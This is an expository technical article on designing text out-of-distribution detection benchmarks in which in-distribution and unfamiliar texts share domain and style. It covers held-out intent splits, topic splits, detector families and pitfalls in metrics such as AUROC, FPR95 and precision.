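# Building text benchmarks that test for unfamiliar meaning when domain and style are held fixed

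## What must change and what must stay fixed

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection flags inputs outside the kind of data a machine-learning system learned from or should handle. Inputs of the familiar kind are called in-distribution (ID). A text classifier needs a detector because it assigns one of its known labels to every text, even when none of them fits. A benchmark mixes ID and OOD texts and measures how well a detector's scores separate the two groups. If the OOD texts come from another website or run three times as long, a detector can do well on the benchmark without responding to what the texts mean. A test for unfamiliar meaning therefore needs ID and OOD texts that differ in meaning but share domain and style.

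Suppose a bank's assistant sorts customers' messages by intent, meaning what the customer wants. It has an intent for transfers but none for checking a balance. The first of three messages is "can you shunt fifty quid across to my savings", a transfer request in slang that never occurs in the training data. The second is "how much have I got in my account?", and the third is a paragraph from a film review.

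| Message | Meaning | Domain and style | Right response | Benchmark that tests it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer request in slang | Known | Changed | Answer | Background-shift or robustness test |
| Balance request | New | Unchanged | Flag | Matched test set |
| Film review | New | Changed | Flag | Test set from an unrelated dataset |

Off-topic text like the film review is the easy case, and it makes up nearly all of the out-of-scope queries in CLINC, a widely used test set. CLINC contains assistant queries for 15 intents in each of ten domains, and its out-of-scope queries match none of those intents. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, read 100 of the out-of-scope queries and found four about banking and none about credit cards. They then built a harder test by removing five of the 15 banking intents from training,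 choosing ones close in meaning to the ten that stayed. With five training examples per intent, a classifier based on the language model RoBERTa detected 97.0% of CLINC's own out-of-scope queries and 78.4% of the removed banking ones. Its accuracy on queries that matched a trained intent was 83.8% in both tests.

### Semantic and background features

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, put the distinction into equations. They assume that any representation of a text x splits into semantic features s, which help to determine its label y, and background features b, which do not:

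x = (s, b)

p(x) = p(s) · p(b)

p(b | y) = p(b)

p(s | y) ≠ p(s)

The second line makes the two parts independent. The third makes the background independent of the label, and the fourth makes the semantic part depend on the label. A semantic shift is a change in the distribution of s, typically because a class appears that was not in the training data. A background shift is a change in b while the set of meanings stays the same. The idea goes back to *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019), which deals mainly with DNA sequences and offers text as a parallel case, with common function words as background and content words as the semantic part.

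The label set, not the equations, determines which features of a text are semantic. In news classification the labels are topics, so an article on an unseen topic is a semantic shift. In sentiment analysis the labels are "positive" and "negative", so words like "best" and "beautifully" indicate the label, and whether the review is about a film or a book is background. Moving from films to books is therefore a semantic shift for a topic classifier but a background shift for a sentiment classifier, so a benchmark builder has to choose the task before deciding what to hold constant.

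*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) objects to this use of "semantics" because the word is hard to define rigorously. It proposes defining the semantic features of in-distribution data as those absent from a contrasting dataset. That definition seems worse for the present purpose, because if newspaper articles were contrasted with tweets, the articles' formal tone would count as part of their meaning.

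Researchers also disagree about whether a detector should flag background shifts at all. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), an image benchmark, counts a blurry photograph of a dog as ID because it still shows a dog. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defends rejecting such inputs where mistakes have serious consequences, since accuracy on them tends to drop. Arora and colleagues report mixed results. A sentiment classifier trained on film-review sentences scored 93.8% on the same kind of data and 94.4% on business reviews, but a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another fell from 90.1% to 77.9% on a second dataset for the same task. In a test of unfamiliar meaning, however, the slang transfer request is ID, and flagging it is a false alarm.

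The assumption of two independent parts fails in real text, because new meanings bring new words. Arora and colleagues took encyclopedia entries from 14 classes, used four classes as ID and the other ten as OOD, and trained a simple model on labeled word counts to tell the two groups apart. It scored 99.6 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. On news texts split by topic, the same procedure reached only 72.0. An entry about a plant needs words that an entry about a company does not. These words convey the new meaning, so they are not a defect in the test set.

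The main difficulty is features that follow the class without being part of its meaning. Fraud reports may well be longer and angrier than balance queries, in which case length and tone depend on the label and the third equation is false. The DNA data of Ren and colleagues has a similar problem, because their background statistic was the share of G and C bases in a sequence, and related bacteria tend to have similar shares. Arora and colleagues say they adopted the split for simplicity. A benchmark can hold fixed whatever could vary without altering the label, and then measure what is left over. Held-out classes, topic splits within one source, minimal edits and model-written near misses (OOD texts that imitate ID ones) differ in how much they hold fixed.

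### Three families of detector

Most detectors compute a single number for each text and compare it with a threshold. They fall into three families according to where the number comes from.

A confidence-based detector uses the classifier itself. The classifier outputs a probability for each label k, and the standard score, maximum softmax probability, is the largest of them:

MSP(x) = maxₖ p(y = k | x)

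Low values suggest an unfamiliar text.

Likelihood-based detectors use a language model trained on the ID texts. The usual score is perplexity, computed from the probability of each of the T tokens (words or pieces of words) given those before it:

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) )

If every token has probability 1/20, the perplexity is 20. High values suggest an unfamiliar text. Arora and colleagues' printed formula lacks the minus sign, so it gives 1/PPL. Chen and colleagues use 1/PPL as their score, and low values mean OOD. Dividing by T matters because every extra token otherwise lowers the likelihood. When Arora and colleagues tried the undivided version with paragraph-long film reviews as ID and single sentences as OOD, it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round.

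The third family, distance-based detectors, turns each text into an embedding z, a list of numbers taken from inside a neural network, and measures how far z lies from the training embeddings. Mahalanobis distance compares z with the mean μₖ of each class and uses the covariance matrix C of the training embeddings to discount directions in which they already vary widely:

MD(x) = minₖ (z − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

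The alternative is the plain distance ‖z − zₙ‖ to the n-th nearest training text. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) point out in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* that this distance avoids the Mahalanobis score's assumption that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud.

### Why confidence does not depend on background

The first two families respond to different parts of a text, and Bayes' rule shows why. For an ideal classifier, one that knows the true probabilities:

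p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / p(x)

= p(s | y) p(b | y) p(y) / [p(s) p(b)]

= p(s | y) p(y) / p(s)

The last step uses p(b | y) = p(b), so the background term cancels, but it remains in the likelihood, where log p(x) = log p(s) + log p(b).

Suppose the assistant has two equally common intents, transfers and lost cards. A message's content has probability 0.08 among transfers and 0.02 among lost cards, so the confidence in transfers is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.02) = 0.8. The content's overall probability is the average of the two, 0.05. In the customers' usual register, with p(b) = 0.1, the likelihood of the whole message is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. In slang, with p(b) = 0.001, the likelihood falls a hundredfold to 0.00005, but the confidence is still 0.8.

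The second line of the derivation needs an assumption not listed earlier, that s and b are independent within each label. Sarcasm violates this assumption. Suppose half of the reviews are worded favourably and one writer in ten is sarcastic, regardless of wording. Tone alone then doesn't help predict the verdict, and all the earlier equations hold. But tone and wording together determine the verdict, so a classifier that ignored tone would do worse.

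Even when confidence doesn't depend on background, it can be a poor measure of new meaning. If a message's content is a hundred times rarer under both intents, at 0.0008 and 0.0002, the confidence is still 0.8, because only the ratio counts. The central criticism in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) is that uncertainty about which known label fits differs from the probability that none does. In Zhang and colleagues' banking test, the removed intents often received confidence as high as supported ones. To check whether shared vocabulary was the cause, they masked the five words that each confusable pair of intents most often had in common, but most of the confusions remained. With "bill" and "pay" masked, the model still assigned a question about when a water bill was due to the supported intent for bill balances, with confidence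 0.84.

Likelihood has the opposite weakness. When Ren and colleagues trained a generative model on DNA from known bacteria, the likelihoods of known and unknown species largely overlapped and depended heavily on the share of G and C bases. To correct for this, they trained a second model on randomly mutated sequences, which keep the background statistics but lose the finer patterns, and subtracted its log-likelihood from the first model's. If both models capture the background equally well, the background terms cancel.

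Distance-based detectors can catch or miss a change of domain, depending on the network that supplies the embeddings. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, prove that if all the training data come from one domain, an ideally compressed classifier keeps no information about domain in its internal representation. Real networks compress less completely, and the supporting experiments use images, but the result suggests that a detector using embeddings from a fine-tuned classifier may miss a change of domain that it would catch using embeddings from a general pre-trained model. These differences are large enough to reverse the ranking of detectors between semantic and background shifts.

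### AUROC and FPR95

Nearly every paper uses two measures, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD text scores as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen ID text. Chance is 0.5, and a value well below that means the detector tends to score ID texts as more unfamiliar than OOD texts. Some papers multiply AUROC by 100. FPR95 is the error rate on one group when the threshold is set so that the detector classifies 95% of the other group correctly.

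Suppose 20 ID texts have unfamiliarity scores of 1 through 20, and of 20 OOD texts, fifteen score 30, four score 10.5 and one scores 0.5. AUROC is the fraction of the 400 possible ID–OOD pairs in which the OOD text scores higher. The fifteen texts that score 30 are higher than all 20 ID texts, which gives 300 such pairs. The four that score 10.5 are each higher than ten ID texts, which adds 40, and the last is higher than none. AUROC is therefore 340/400 = 0.85.

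Here, the same detector and data give two FPR95 values, depending on which class counts as positive. To catch 19 of the 20 OOD texts, the threshold must drop to 10.5, where ten ID texts are wrongly flagged and FPR95 is 50%. To accept 19 of the 20 ID texts, the threshold must rise to 20, where five OOD texts are wrongly accepted and FPR95 is 25%.

Papers use both versions, often without saying which. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) criticizes studies for citing one another while switching between them. Two of the main papers on text differ in this way. Arora and colleagues report the share of ID texts wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD texts. Chen and colleagues report the share of OOD texts wrongly accepted when it accepts 95% of ID texts. Both call the result FAR95. For perplexity on held-out classes of the same news dataset,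 the first paper gives 88.5 and the second 93.5. These figures count errors on different groups, so their similarity does not show that one result replicates the other. AUROC avoids this problem because it treats the groups symmetrically.

### Near and far

Researchers call the balance request "near-OOD" and the film review "far-OOD". Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, define near-OOD texts as ones from the same domain as the ID texts but from different classes. They tested Meta's LLaMA language models without further training, scoring each text by the angle between embeddings. With film-review sentences as ID and texts from unrelated datasets as OOD, the 7-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.990 and wrongly accepted 0.6% of OOD texts when set to accept 95% of ID texts. With half of CLINC's banking intents as ID and the other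 half as OOD, its AUROC was only about 0.1 lower, at 0.891, but it wrongly accepted 58.7% of OOD texts. The 65-billion-parameter model wrongly accepted 20.0% in the same banking test.

Benchmarks define "near" differently, and not every definition holds domain and style fixed. *MultiOOD* (2024), a benchmark for video and other media, reserves the word for splits of a single dataset, where only the classes differ. *OpenOOD v1.5* sorts its smaller image sets by content, but for ImageNet, which has a thousand varied categories, it sorts by how badly existing detectors perform. A set can be hard for reasons unrelated to new meaning, such as wrong labels, so difficulty is poor evidence that domain and style match. *OpenAutoNLU* (2026), a software library for text classification, makes a finer distinction between held-out classes in the same broad category as the ID classes and held-out classes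 elsewhere in the dataset.

The looser usage has measurable effects. In *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on seven classes of news headlines. Their near-OOD group included both the remaining headline classes and a collection of tweets on similar topics. The in-distribution headlines average 9.95 words, the held-out headlines 9.77 and the tweets 29.8. A nearest-neighbour detector scored an AUROC of 80.1 on the held-out headlines and 92.9 on the tweets. Length may not explain the whole difference, since tweets also have their own vocabulary and sentence structure. Only the held-out headlines are near-distribution in the sense used here, because they change the meaning but share the domain and style.

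## Holding out classes from one labelled corpus

The simplest way to get new meaning in a familiar style is to withhold some classes of a labelled corpus from training and use their texts as the OOD half of the test. Both halves then come from the same source and the same kind of writer, and the labels already exist, so building the benchmark takes little work beyond the training runs. Its weak points are the choice of classes and the scoring, either of which can change a result by ten points or more.

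### The procedure

The builder starts with a corpus that has one source and one collection method. A dataset with a single name may still combine several of either. For example, if a bank's fraud reports all came from phone transcripts and its balance queries from a chat window, withholding the fraud reports would also withhold the phone transcripts.

Near-duplicates should stay on the same side of the train/test split. CLINC's translation intent, for example, contains both "how do i say hello in french" and "how would i say hello in french". If one goes into training and the other into the ID test set, the test query looks familiar because it nearly copies a training query. No OOD query can have such a match, so the pair inflates the detector's score.

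Next the builder chooses the classes to withhold and removes them from everything that shapes the detector: the training data, the data for setting thresholds and learning rates, and any examples in a prompt. An encoder already fine-tuned on the whole corpus has been exposed to the withheld classes. A large language model's pre-training data may include a public corpus, and the builder cannot undo that.

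The test counts then need balancing, because the same number of classes can contain different numbers of texts. In *Text Meets Topology*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) built test sets from collections of linked documents, such as papers that cite one another. They made three splits of Cora, a collection of 2,708 computer-science papers in seven classes, and withheld three classes in each. The OOD side contained 941, 1,296 and 1,587 papers, or between 35% and 59% of the total.

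A cap on each class keeps the large ones from dominating. In *Navigating the Unknown*, Sali and Toraman (2025) tested detectors for dialogue systems with at most ten test messages per intent on the public datasets. *OpenAutoNLU* instead sets the total number of OOD texts to the 95th percentile of ID class sizes and divides it equally among three types of OOD text. If the total were 150, each type would get 50 texts, which seems too few for comparing detectors because a single text would change an error rate by two percentage points. In its full-data runs, *OpenAutoNLU* also drops every class with fewer than 100 training examples. This favours common requests, but the requests a deployed assistant has never seen are probably rare.

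Finally, the builder repeats the process with different withheld classes. Retraining with new random seeds isn't enough, because the withheld classes stay the same. Suppose a detector catches 95%, 90%, 85%, 70% and 52% of the queries from five withheld intents. Its average across the intents is 78.4%, but it would be 85% without the last one, regardless of how many queries each intent has. If a domain has 15 intents, the builder can divide them into three groups of five and withhold each group in turn. This takes only three training runs and uses every intent as OOD once.

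Sali and Toraman withhold a quarter of the intents as a fixed OOD set, then train on 33%, 66% and 100% of the remaining intents, with each larger selection containing the smaller ones. This separates the effect of supporting more intents from the effect of changing the OOD queries.

### Choosing the classes

The natural default is to withhold classes at random. This estimates performance on an average unseen class, provided that future classes resemble those in the corpus. The test's difficulty depends on how many classes the builder withholds. Suppose each intent closely resembles one other, as "freeze my account" resembles "why is my account blocked". Under the 80/20 split in *OpenAutoNLU*, a withheld intent's close match stays in training about 80% of the time. Under the 50/50 split that Sali and Toraman use to compare methods, it stays about half the time, so a larger share of withheld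 intents have no close match in training.

A single random draw can also make the test easier by chance. Zhang and colleagues withheld 27 random intents from BANKING77, a collection of queries to a bank labelled with 77 narrow intents. The draw removed the separate intents for a card, a virtual card and a contactless card not working. With all three withheld, a classifier cannot mistake a query about one for either of the others.

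For their CLINC tests, Zhang and colleagues chose the classes by hand so that each domain would be confusing:

| Domain | Withheld intents | Similar intents that stayed in training |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | Account balance, bill due date, minimum payment, freezing an account, transfers | Bill balance, paying a bill, blocked account, transactions |
| Credit cards | Lost card, improving a credit score, rewards balance, application status, replacement time | Credit score, redeeming rewards, damaged card, new card |

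Choosing the held-out classes by hand makes the test harder on purpose, so the result applies to confusable requests and is weak evidence of how often a detector fails on new requests in general. The choice also depends on one person's idea of similarity. Annotators may disagree about the boundary between very close classes, and BANKING77 is known to contain label errors.

The builder can automate the choice by averaging the embeddings of each class and withholding the classes whose averages lie closest to that of a class that stays. This is repeatable and scales to hundreds of classes, but it favours some detectors over others. If the same encoder later supplies a distance-based detector, the builder has selected the classes on which that detector is expected to fail. Embeddings also reflect length and tone, so two classes may lie close together for reasons unrelated to meaning. Using a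 different encoder for selection reduces the bias against that detector, but length and tone can still affect which classes are withheld.

Wang and colleagues had a language model choose which classes to withhold. They gave it the names and descriptions of the classes, the number to withhold, and one of two criteria. Under "thematic similarity" it had to pick classes that resembled some of those remaining, and under "thematic dissimilarity" the classes least like the rest. It returned a list of class numbers without reasons. They identify the model as Claude in the main text but as GPT-4o in the appendix.

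The paper also reverses the labels "similar" and "dissimilar" between its list of withheld classes and its results, on all seven datasets. With the labels as they stand in the list, a detector based on maximum softmax probability had these AUROCs, multiplied by 100:

| Dataset | Random | Similar | Dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (papers) | 84.8 | 86.8 | 78.4 |
| Citeseer (papers) | 75.6 | 79.9 | 78.9 |
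| WikiCS (encyclopedia articles) | 64.1 | 73.0 | 78.3 |
| History books | 55.8 | 68.9 | 82.0 |
| Children's books | 64.0 | 58.3 | 60.9 |
| Photo products | 77.3 | 59.2 | 77.5 |
| Computer products | 50.0 | 64.2 | 57.1 |

Similar classes should be harder to detect. They have lower scores on four of the seven datasets, or on three if the labels in the results are correct. The random draw was the hardest of the three on four datasets. Either way, the instruction to the language model did not control difficulty.

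Part of the reason is that, on two datasets, the model's "similar" and "dissimilar" choices divided the classes in the same way. Citeseer has six classes, numbered 0 to 5. The "similar" choice withholds 2, 3 and 4, and the "dissimilar" choice withholds 0, 1 and 5. Each choice withholds the classes that the other retains, so the withheld classes are exactly as similar to the retained ones in both. The same happened with the ten classes of computer products.

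The experiment's scores also do not measure textual difficulty alone, because the classifier used the links between documents as well as their text. Each strategy produced one set of classes per dataset, and the three runs behind each score differ only in their random seeds. The "random" scores therefore reflect one draw per dataset, and another draw might have produced the easiest set of the three strategies. A language model may still help propose classes to withhold when there are hundreds to choose from, but the builder has to check the proposal. One check is to train a simple classifier on all the classes and count how often it confuses a withheld class with a retained one.

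The choice of which classes to hold out also changes the ID task, however they are chosen. On Citeseer, Wang and colleagues' classifier was 74.1% accurate with all six classes, 77.7% with classes 2, 3 and 4 removed, and 88.5% with classes 1, 3 and 5 removed. A confidence-based detector depends on that classifier, so two splits can differ in AUROC because one leaves an easier classification problem.

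### One domain or ten

A random split of all 150 CLINC150 intents, which cover ten domains, matches ID and OOD texts less closely than a split inside one domain. AUROC compares every OOD text with every ID text. Each withheld intent shares its domain with 14 of the other 149 intents, so on average only 9.4% of the comparisons in a random split are between queries from the same domain. The rest are between queries from different domains, such as a withheld translation request and a supported banking query.

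In a random split, nearly every domain keeps some of its intents, so the withheld queries come from familiar domains. But domains differ in phrasing, length and typical classifier confidence, and a random split can withhold more intents from some domains than from others. If a builder withholds 30 of the 150 intents, a domain loses three on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.5, so one domain may lose a single intent and another five. If the detector gives high unfamiliarity scores to everything from the second domain, its AUROC rises even if it cannot tell that domain's new intents from its old ones. The builder can remove this effect by withholding the same number of intents from every domain, computing AUROC within each domain and averaging the ten results.

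The experiments of Sali and Toraman seem at first to confirm that one domain is harder. With half the intents withheld, their baseline, a small classifier that flags any message below 0.9 confidence, caught 42.5% of OOD messages on single-domain BANKING77 and 56.0% on CLINC150. But it caught 78.5% on another finance dataset and 81.7% on the authors' own banking data, which are also single domains. The amount of training data offers a better explanation:

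| Dataset | Domains | Training examples per intent | OOD messages caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING77 | 1 | 130 | 42.5% |
| CLINC150 | 10 | 100 | 56.0% |
| DSTC Finance | 1 | 15 | 78.5% |
| In-house banking | 1 | 10 | 81.7% |
| In-house insurance | 1 | 5 | 85.6% |
| In-house telecoms | 1 | 5 | 86.3% |

The share caught rises as the number of examples falls. A classifier with few examples probably assigns lower confidence to every message, so a fixed threshold of 0.9 flags more messages of both kinds. To isolate the effect of domain, an experimenter would need two splits of one corpus with equal numbers of intents and examples, one within a single domain and one across all ten.

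### Withheld intents against general out-of-scope queries

Zhang and colleagues asked how much harder withheld intents are to detect than CLINC's general out-of-scope queries, which are nearly all off-topic. They redivided the corpus so that each retained intent had 50 queries each for training, development (choosing settings) and testing, while each withheld intent had 80 for development and 70 for testing. This gave each CLINC domain 500 in-scope test queries and 350 from withheld intents, alongside 1,000 general out-of-scope ones.

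They fine-tuned five pre-trained models on a few examples per intent and used maximum softmax probability as the detector's score. RoBERTa generally did best. The table below shows its results with five training examples per intent. The last column is calculated from the others. Multiplying recall by the number of out-of-scope queries gives the number of correct flags, and precision then gives the number of false ones.

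| Test | Out-of-scope queries | In-scope accuracy | Recall | Precision | In-scope queries wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, withheld | 350 | 83.8 | 78.4 | 78.6 | 15% |
| Banking, general | 1,000 | 83.8 | 97.0 | 92.9 | 15% |
| Credit cards, withheld | 350 | 64.5 | 86.8 | 63.3 | 35% |
| Credit cards, general | 1,000 | 81.2 | 96.7 | 91.4 | 18% |
| BANKING77, withheld | 1,080 | 43.0 | 83.1 | 46.3 | 52% |
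| BANKING77, general | 1,000 | 62.1 | 93.9 | 68.7 | 21% |

Recall is the share of out-of-scope queries that the detector flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. In-scope accuracy counts a wrongly flagged query as an error. Most of the errors here are of this type, and the classifier rarely picks the wrong supported intent.

The banking rows give the cleanest comparison. In-scope accuracy and its spread across runs are identical in both rows, so the drop in recall does not come from a change in how the detector treated supported queries. The standard deviation of recall was 6.2 points for the withheld intents and 0.9 in the other row. These figures reflect variation across repeated training runs, but not the uncertainty from having chosen only five intents.

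The BANKING77 rows isolate meaning less well. That corpus has no out-of-scope queries of its own, so Zhang and colleagues took the general ones from CLINC. These queries differ from the ID ones in source as well as meaning, so the change of source may explain some of the gap between 83.1% and 93.9%.

### Precision depends on the mix

The table seems to show that precision on banking also drops sharply for withheld intents, from 92.9% to 78.6%. Most of that drop comes from the sizes of the two test sets. If a detector has recall r on n out-of-scope queries and wrongly flags a fraction f of m in-scope queries, then

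precision = rn / (rn + fm)

Precision therefore changes with n even when the detector does not. In the banking test, RoBERTa correctly flagged about 274 of the 350 withheld queries and wrongly flagged about 75 of the 500 in-scope ones, for a precision of 274 / 349, or 78.6%. On the general queries it had 970 correct flags and about 74 false ones, for a precision of 92.9%. With 1,000 withheld queries in the banking test, the same recall would have produced 784 correct flags against the same 75 false ones. Precision would then have been 91.3%, removing nearly 13 of the 14 points between the two tests.

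On credit cards, the same correction raises precision from 63.3% to about 83%, which accounts for about 20 points of the 28-point gap between the two tests. On BANKING77, the two out-of-scope sets are almost the same size, so size doesn't explain the 22-point gap. The detector wrongly flagged 52% of in-scope queries in one test and 21% in the other.

Neither mix looks like real traffic. If 5% of a bank's messages were out of scope and the detector wrongly flagged 15% of the rest, as RoBERTa did on banking, then 1,000 messages would include 50 out-of-scope messages and produce about 142 false alarms. Precision would be about 22% if the out-of-scope messages resembled the withheld intents and 25% if they resembled the general queries. At that mix, precision depends far more on the number of false alarms than on the kind of out-of-scope message.

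The area under the precision–recall curve, which summarizes precision over all thresholds, has the same weakness. On one split of the history books, Wang and colleagues report a Mahalanobis detector with an AUROC of 42.1 out of 100, worse than chance, and an area under the precision–recall curve of 98.7. This is possible only if one group makes up nearly the whole test set. Recall and the false-alarm rate do not depend on the mix, and a reader who has both can calculate precision for any mix.

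### Thresholds tuned on the withheld classes

Zhang and colleagues trained without out-of-scope queries but used them to set the threshold. For each test, they chose the threshold, learning rate and number of passes over the training data that maximized the sum of in-scope accuracy and recall on development data. In the withheld-intent tests, the out-of-scope development queries came from the same intents as the test queries. A real bank could not tune its threshold this way, because it has no examples of the requests it failed to anticipate. The results are therefore probably somewhat optimistic, but measuring by how much would require a run whose threshold was set from in-scope data alone.

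Tuning also gave the two tests different thresholds, so their recall figures may not be comparable. On banking, the model ELECTRA caught 89.4% of queries from withheld intents and 87.3% of general ones. This doesn't show that withheld intents are easier to detect, because ELECTRA caught more of them by flagging more queries of every kind. It wrongly flagged about 34% of supported queries in the withheld-intent test and about 22% in the general test, and its in-scope accuracy was 64.8% and 75.5%, respectively.

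The effect of extra training data is just as easy to misread. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the examples per intent from five to ten, RoBERTa's recall on the withheld banking intents rose from 78.4% to 86.4%, but its in-scope accuracy fell from 83.8% to 76.6%. The sum of the two, which they had tuned for, rose by less than one point.

There are two easy ways to avoid this. One is to set the threshold on ID development data alone, for example so that it accepts 95% of supported queries, and use it in every test. The other is to divide the classes into three groups. Of 15 banking intents, nine could be used for training, three for tuning and three for testing, so that the detector is tuned on unfamiliar intents but scored on different ones. AUROC needs no threshold, but an experimenter can still bias it by choosing the learning rate on OOD data.

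### Masking the shared keywords

Most confusions between withheld and supported intents remained when Zhang and colleagues masked five shared keywords per pair, so shared vocabulary did not seem to explain them. The model, RoBERTa trained on all the available examples, tended to assign each withheld intent to one or two particular supported ones. They chose the keywords by taking the pairs it confused most often, dropping common function words and counting the words that the two intents shared. For bill due dates and bill balances, "bill" occurred 60 times, and "pay" and "need" nine times each. For improving a credit score and checking one, "credit" occurred 99 times and "score" 76 times.

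They replaced each keyword with the blank symbol that RoBERTa learned to fill during pre-training. One request to improve a credit score became "i'd (blank) to make my (blank) (blank) better", and the model classified it, with a confidence of 0.86, as a request to change a credit limit. They did not mask ten or fifteen words because masking five already left little of many queries.

The result is weaker evidence against the keyword explanation than it first appears. RoBERTa was pre-trained to guess missing words from their neighbours, so it may still predict "bill" for a blank after "my water". The fine-tuning examples contained no blanks, so a masked query is unfamiliar in form as well as in meaning. After masking, the classifier also assigned the credit-score request to a third intent, not the one that had shared its keywords. Its high confidence in that case shows that it is overconfident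 on damaged text, but doesn't explain why it confused the intact queries. Masking five words that the two intents do not share would help to distinguish between these explanations. Paraphrasing the query would avoid the damage.

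## Splitting one source by topic and collecting new text to match

Many corpora have no intents to withhold, but a news site or an encyclopedia already sorts its texts by topic, so a builder can train on some topics and use the rest as the OOD half. Drawing both halves from one publication only partly holds style fixed, because its sections differ in more than subject. Their subjects also overlap. The builder can instead collect new OOD text by the procedure that produced the ID text. This lets the builder decide what is unfamiliar, but it costs more, and departures from the original procedure can bring stylistic cues back.

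### News and encyclopedia splits

*News Category Dataset* (Misra, 2022) describes 210,294 headlines from the American news site HuffPost, each with a short description, authors, a date and one of 42 section labels. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora et al.) builds its news split from a version with 41 sections, treating the five most frequent as ID and the other 36 as OOD. By Misra's counts, the five largest sections are Politics, Wellness, Entertainment, Travel and Style & Beauty, which together contain 43% of the headlines.

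Choosing sections by frequency is repeatable and leaves plenty of training data, but it ignores what the sections are about. In this split, Wellness is ID and Healthy Living, the seventh-largest section, is OOD. By Misra's counts, Healthy Living supplies 6,694 of about 119,700 OOD headlines, or 5.6%. A detector that cannot distinguish its stories from Wellness stories but is perfect on everything else would reach an AUROC of 0.972. The loss is small here, but would be much larger if Healthy Living were one of only a few withheld sections. The archive also has separate "Arts & Culture" and "Culture & Arts" sections. Both are OOD in this split, so their overlap does no harm, but a random split could put one in ID and the other in OOD.

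The encyclopedia split uses DBPedia. In *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (2015), Zhang, Zhao and LeCun assembled this dataset from the titles and abstracts of Wikipedia articles. Each of its 14 classes has 40,000 training and 5,000 test articles. Arora and colleagues used the first four classes by number as ID. *Text classification with pixel embedding* (2019) lists the first four as companies, educational institutions, artists and athletes.

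Some of the ten OOD classes are much more similar to those four than others. An entry on an office holder is a biography, much like an entry on an athlete, whereas entries on villages, plants and albums differ in both subject and standard format. A single score over all ten classes mixes these cases. Scoring each OOD class separately would show whether a detector can tell politicians from athletes or only detects larger differences, such as between plants and companies.

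### The kFolden sets

*kFolden* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) presents a larger collection of seven constructions, along with a detector of the same name that trains one classifier per label with that label hidden. Four of the constructions are meant to change the topic, and the other three keep the labels and change something else.

| Set | ID texts | OOD texts | Intended change |
|---|---|---|---|
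| Yahoo-FM | Questions on health, science, sports, entertainment and business | Questions on society, education, computers, family and politics | Topic |
| Reuters | Some of ten financial-news topics | The remaining topics | Topic |
| AGNews-FL | World, Sports, Business, Sci/Tech | U.S., Europe, Italia, Software and Development | Topic |
| AGNews-FM | World, Sports, Business, Sci/Tech | Entertainment, Health, Top Stories, Music Feeds | Topic |
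| Yahoo-AGNews-five | The same five question topics as Yahoo-FM | News articles on matching topics | Source |
| 20Newsgroups-6S | 11 newsgroups under six broad labels | Nine other newsgroups under the same labels | Subtopic |
| AGNews-EXT | The four AG News classes | Further articles from the same four classes | Sample of articles |

Yahoo-FM comes closest to a matched test because all its texts come from one question-and-answer site and its classes are equal in size. Yahoo-AGNews-five has the same ID topics but changes the source, so a builder could run one detector on both datasets to distinguish sensitivity to topic from sensitivity to source.

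However, the published pair needs to be rebuilt first. Both ID test sets have 5,000 questions from each of the same five categories, and the training sets differ in size by less than 1%. Yet RoBERTa classifiers were 94.7% accurate on one test set and 82.5% on the other, a difference Li and colleagues do not explain.

Zhang, Zhao and LeCun drew AG News from a corpus of 496,835 articles by more than 2,000 news sources. The articles under a label such as "Music Feeds" may come from only a few of those sources, so topic and publisher may change together. "Top Stories" is not a topic, since an election or a cup final can be a top story. Li and colleagues consider AGNews-FL the harder set because its labels are close in meaning to the ID ones, as "U.S." is to "World". But a report on an American software company's profits could carry either an ID or an OOD label, so part of the difficulty may come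 from familiar stories with OOD labels.

AGNews-EXT probably contains no shift worth detecting. AG News is a sample of the four largest classes in a larger corpus, and the OOD texts are more articles from the same classes and corpus. Detectors scored close to chance, as expected if there is no meaningful shift.

In 20Newsgroups-6S, posts about PC hardware are ID and posts about Mac hardware are OOD, but both have the label "comp". A classifier with six broad labels should label the Mac posts "comp", so flagging them as OOD is a false alarm. If the classifier instead has one label per newsgroup, the Mac posts belong to an unseen class, and the same posts can be used to test for new meaning.

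For the Reuters sets, Li and colleagues removed documents with more than one topic, kept the ten largest topics and trained on nine, six, five, three or two of them. This filtering does not prevent overlap when one topic contains another. In the six-topic version, grain and corn are ID, but wheat is OOD and supplies 71 of the 466 OOD test documents. Accepting a wheat report as grain news is arguably correct. The published counts for the five-topic version also list grain, interest rates and foreign exchange as both ID and OOD. This may be a misprint, but if it is not, 459 of the 704 OOD documents belong to classes the model was trained on.

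### Moving classes from ID to OOD

Arora and colleagues used the HuffPost sections to vary the size of a semantic shift. They started with the 40 most frequent sections as ID and moved ten at a time to the OOD side, so the training data covered fewer of the site's topics after each move. The confidence-based detector's score rose as more sections moved and responded more strongly than perplexity did, so they conclude that confidence is more sensitive to semantic shift.

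The direction of the result is plausible, but the experiment changes two other things along with the shift. Withholding classes can make the ID task easier, and it does here because ten sections are easier to tell apart than 40. The average OOD headline also becomes less like the ID headlines. With 40 of 41 sections in training, almost any new story closely resembles a training story, but with only ten it often doesn't.

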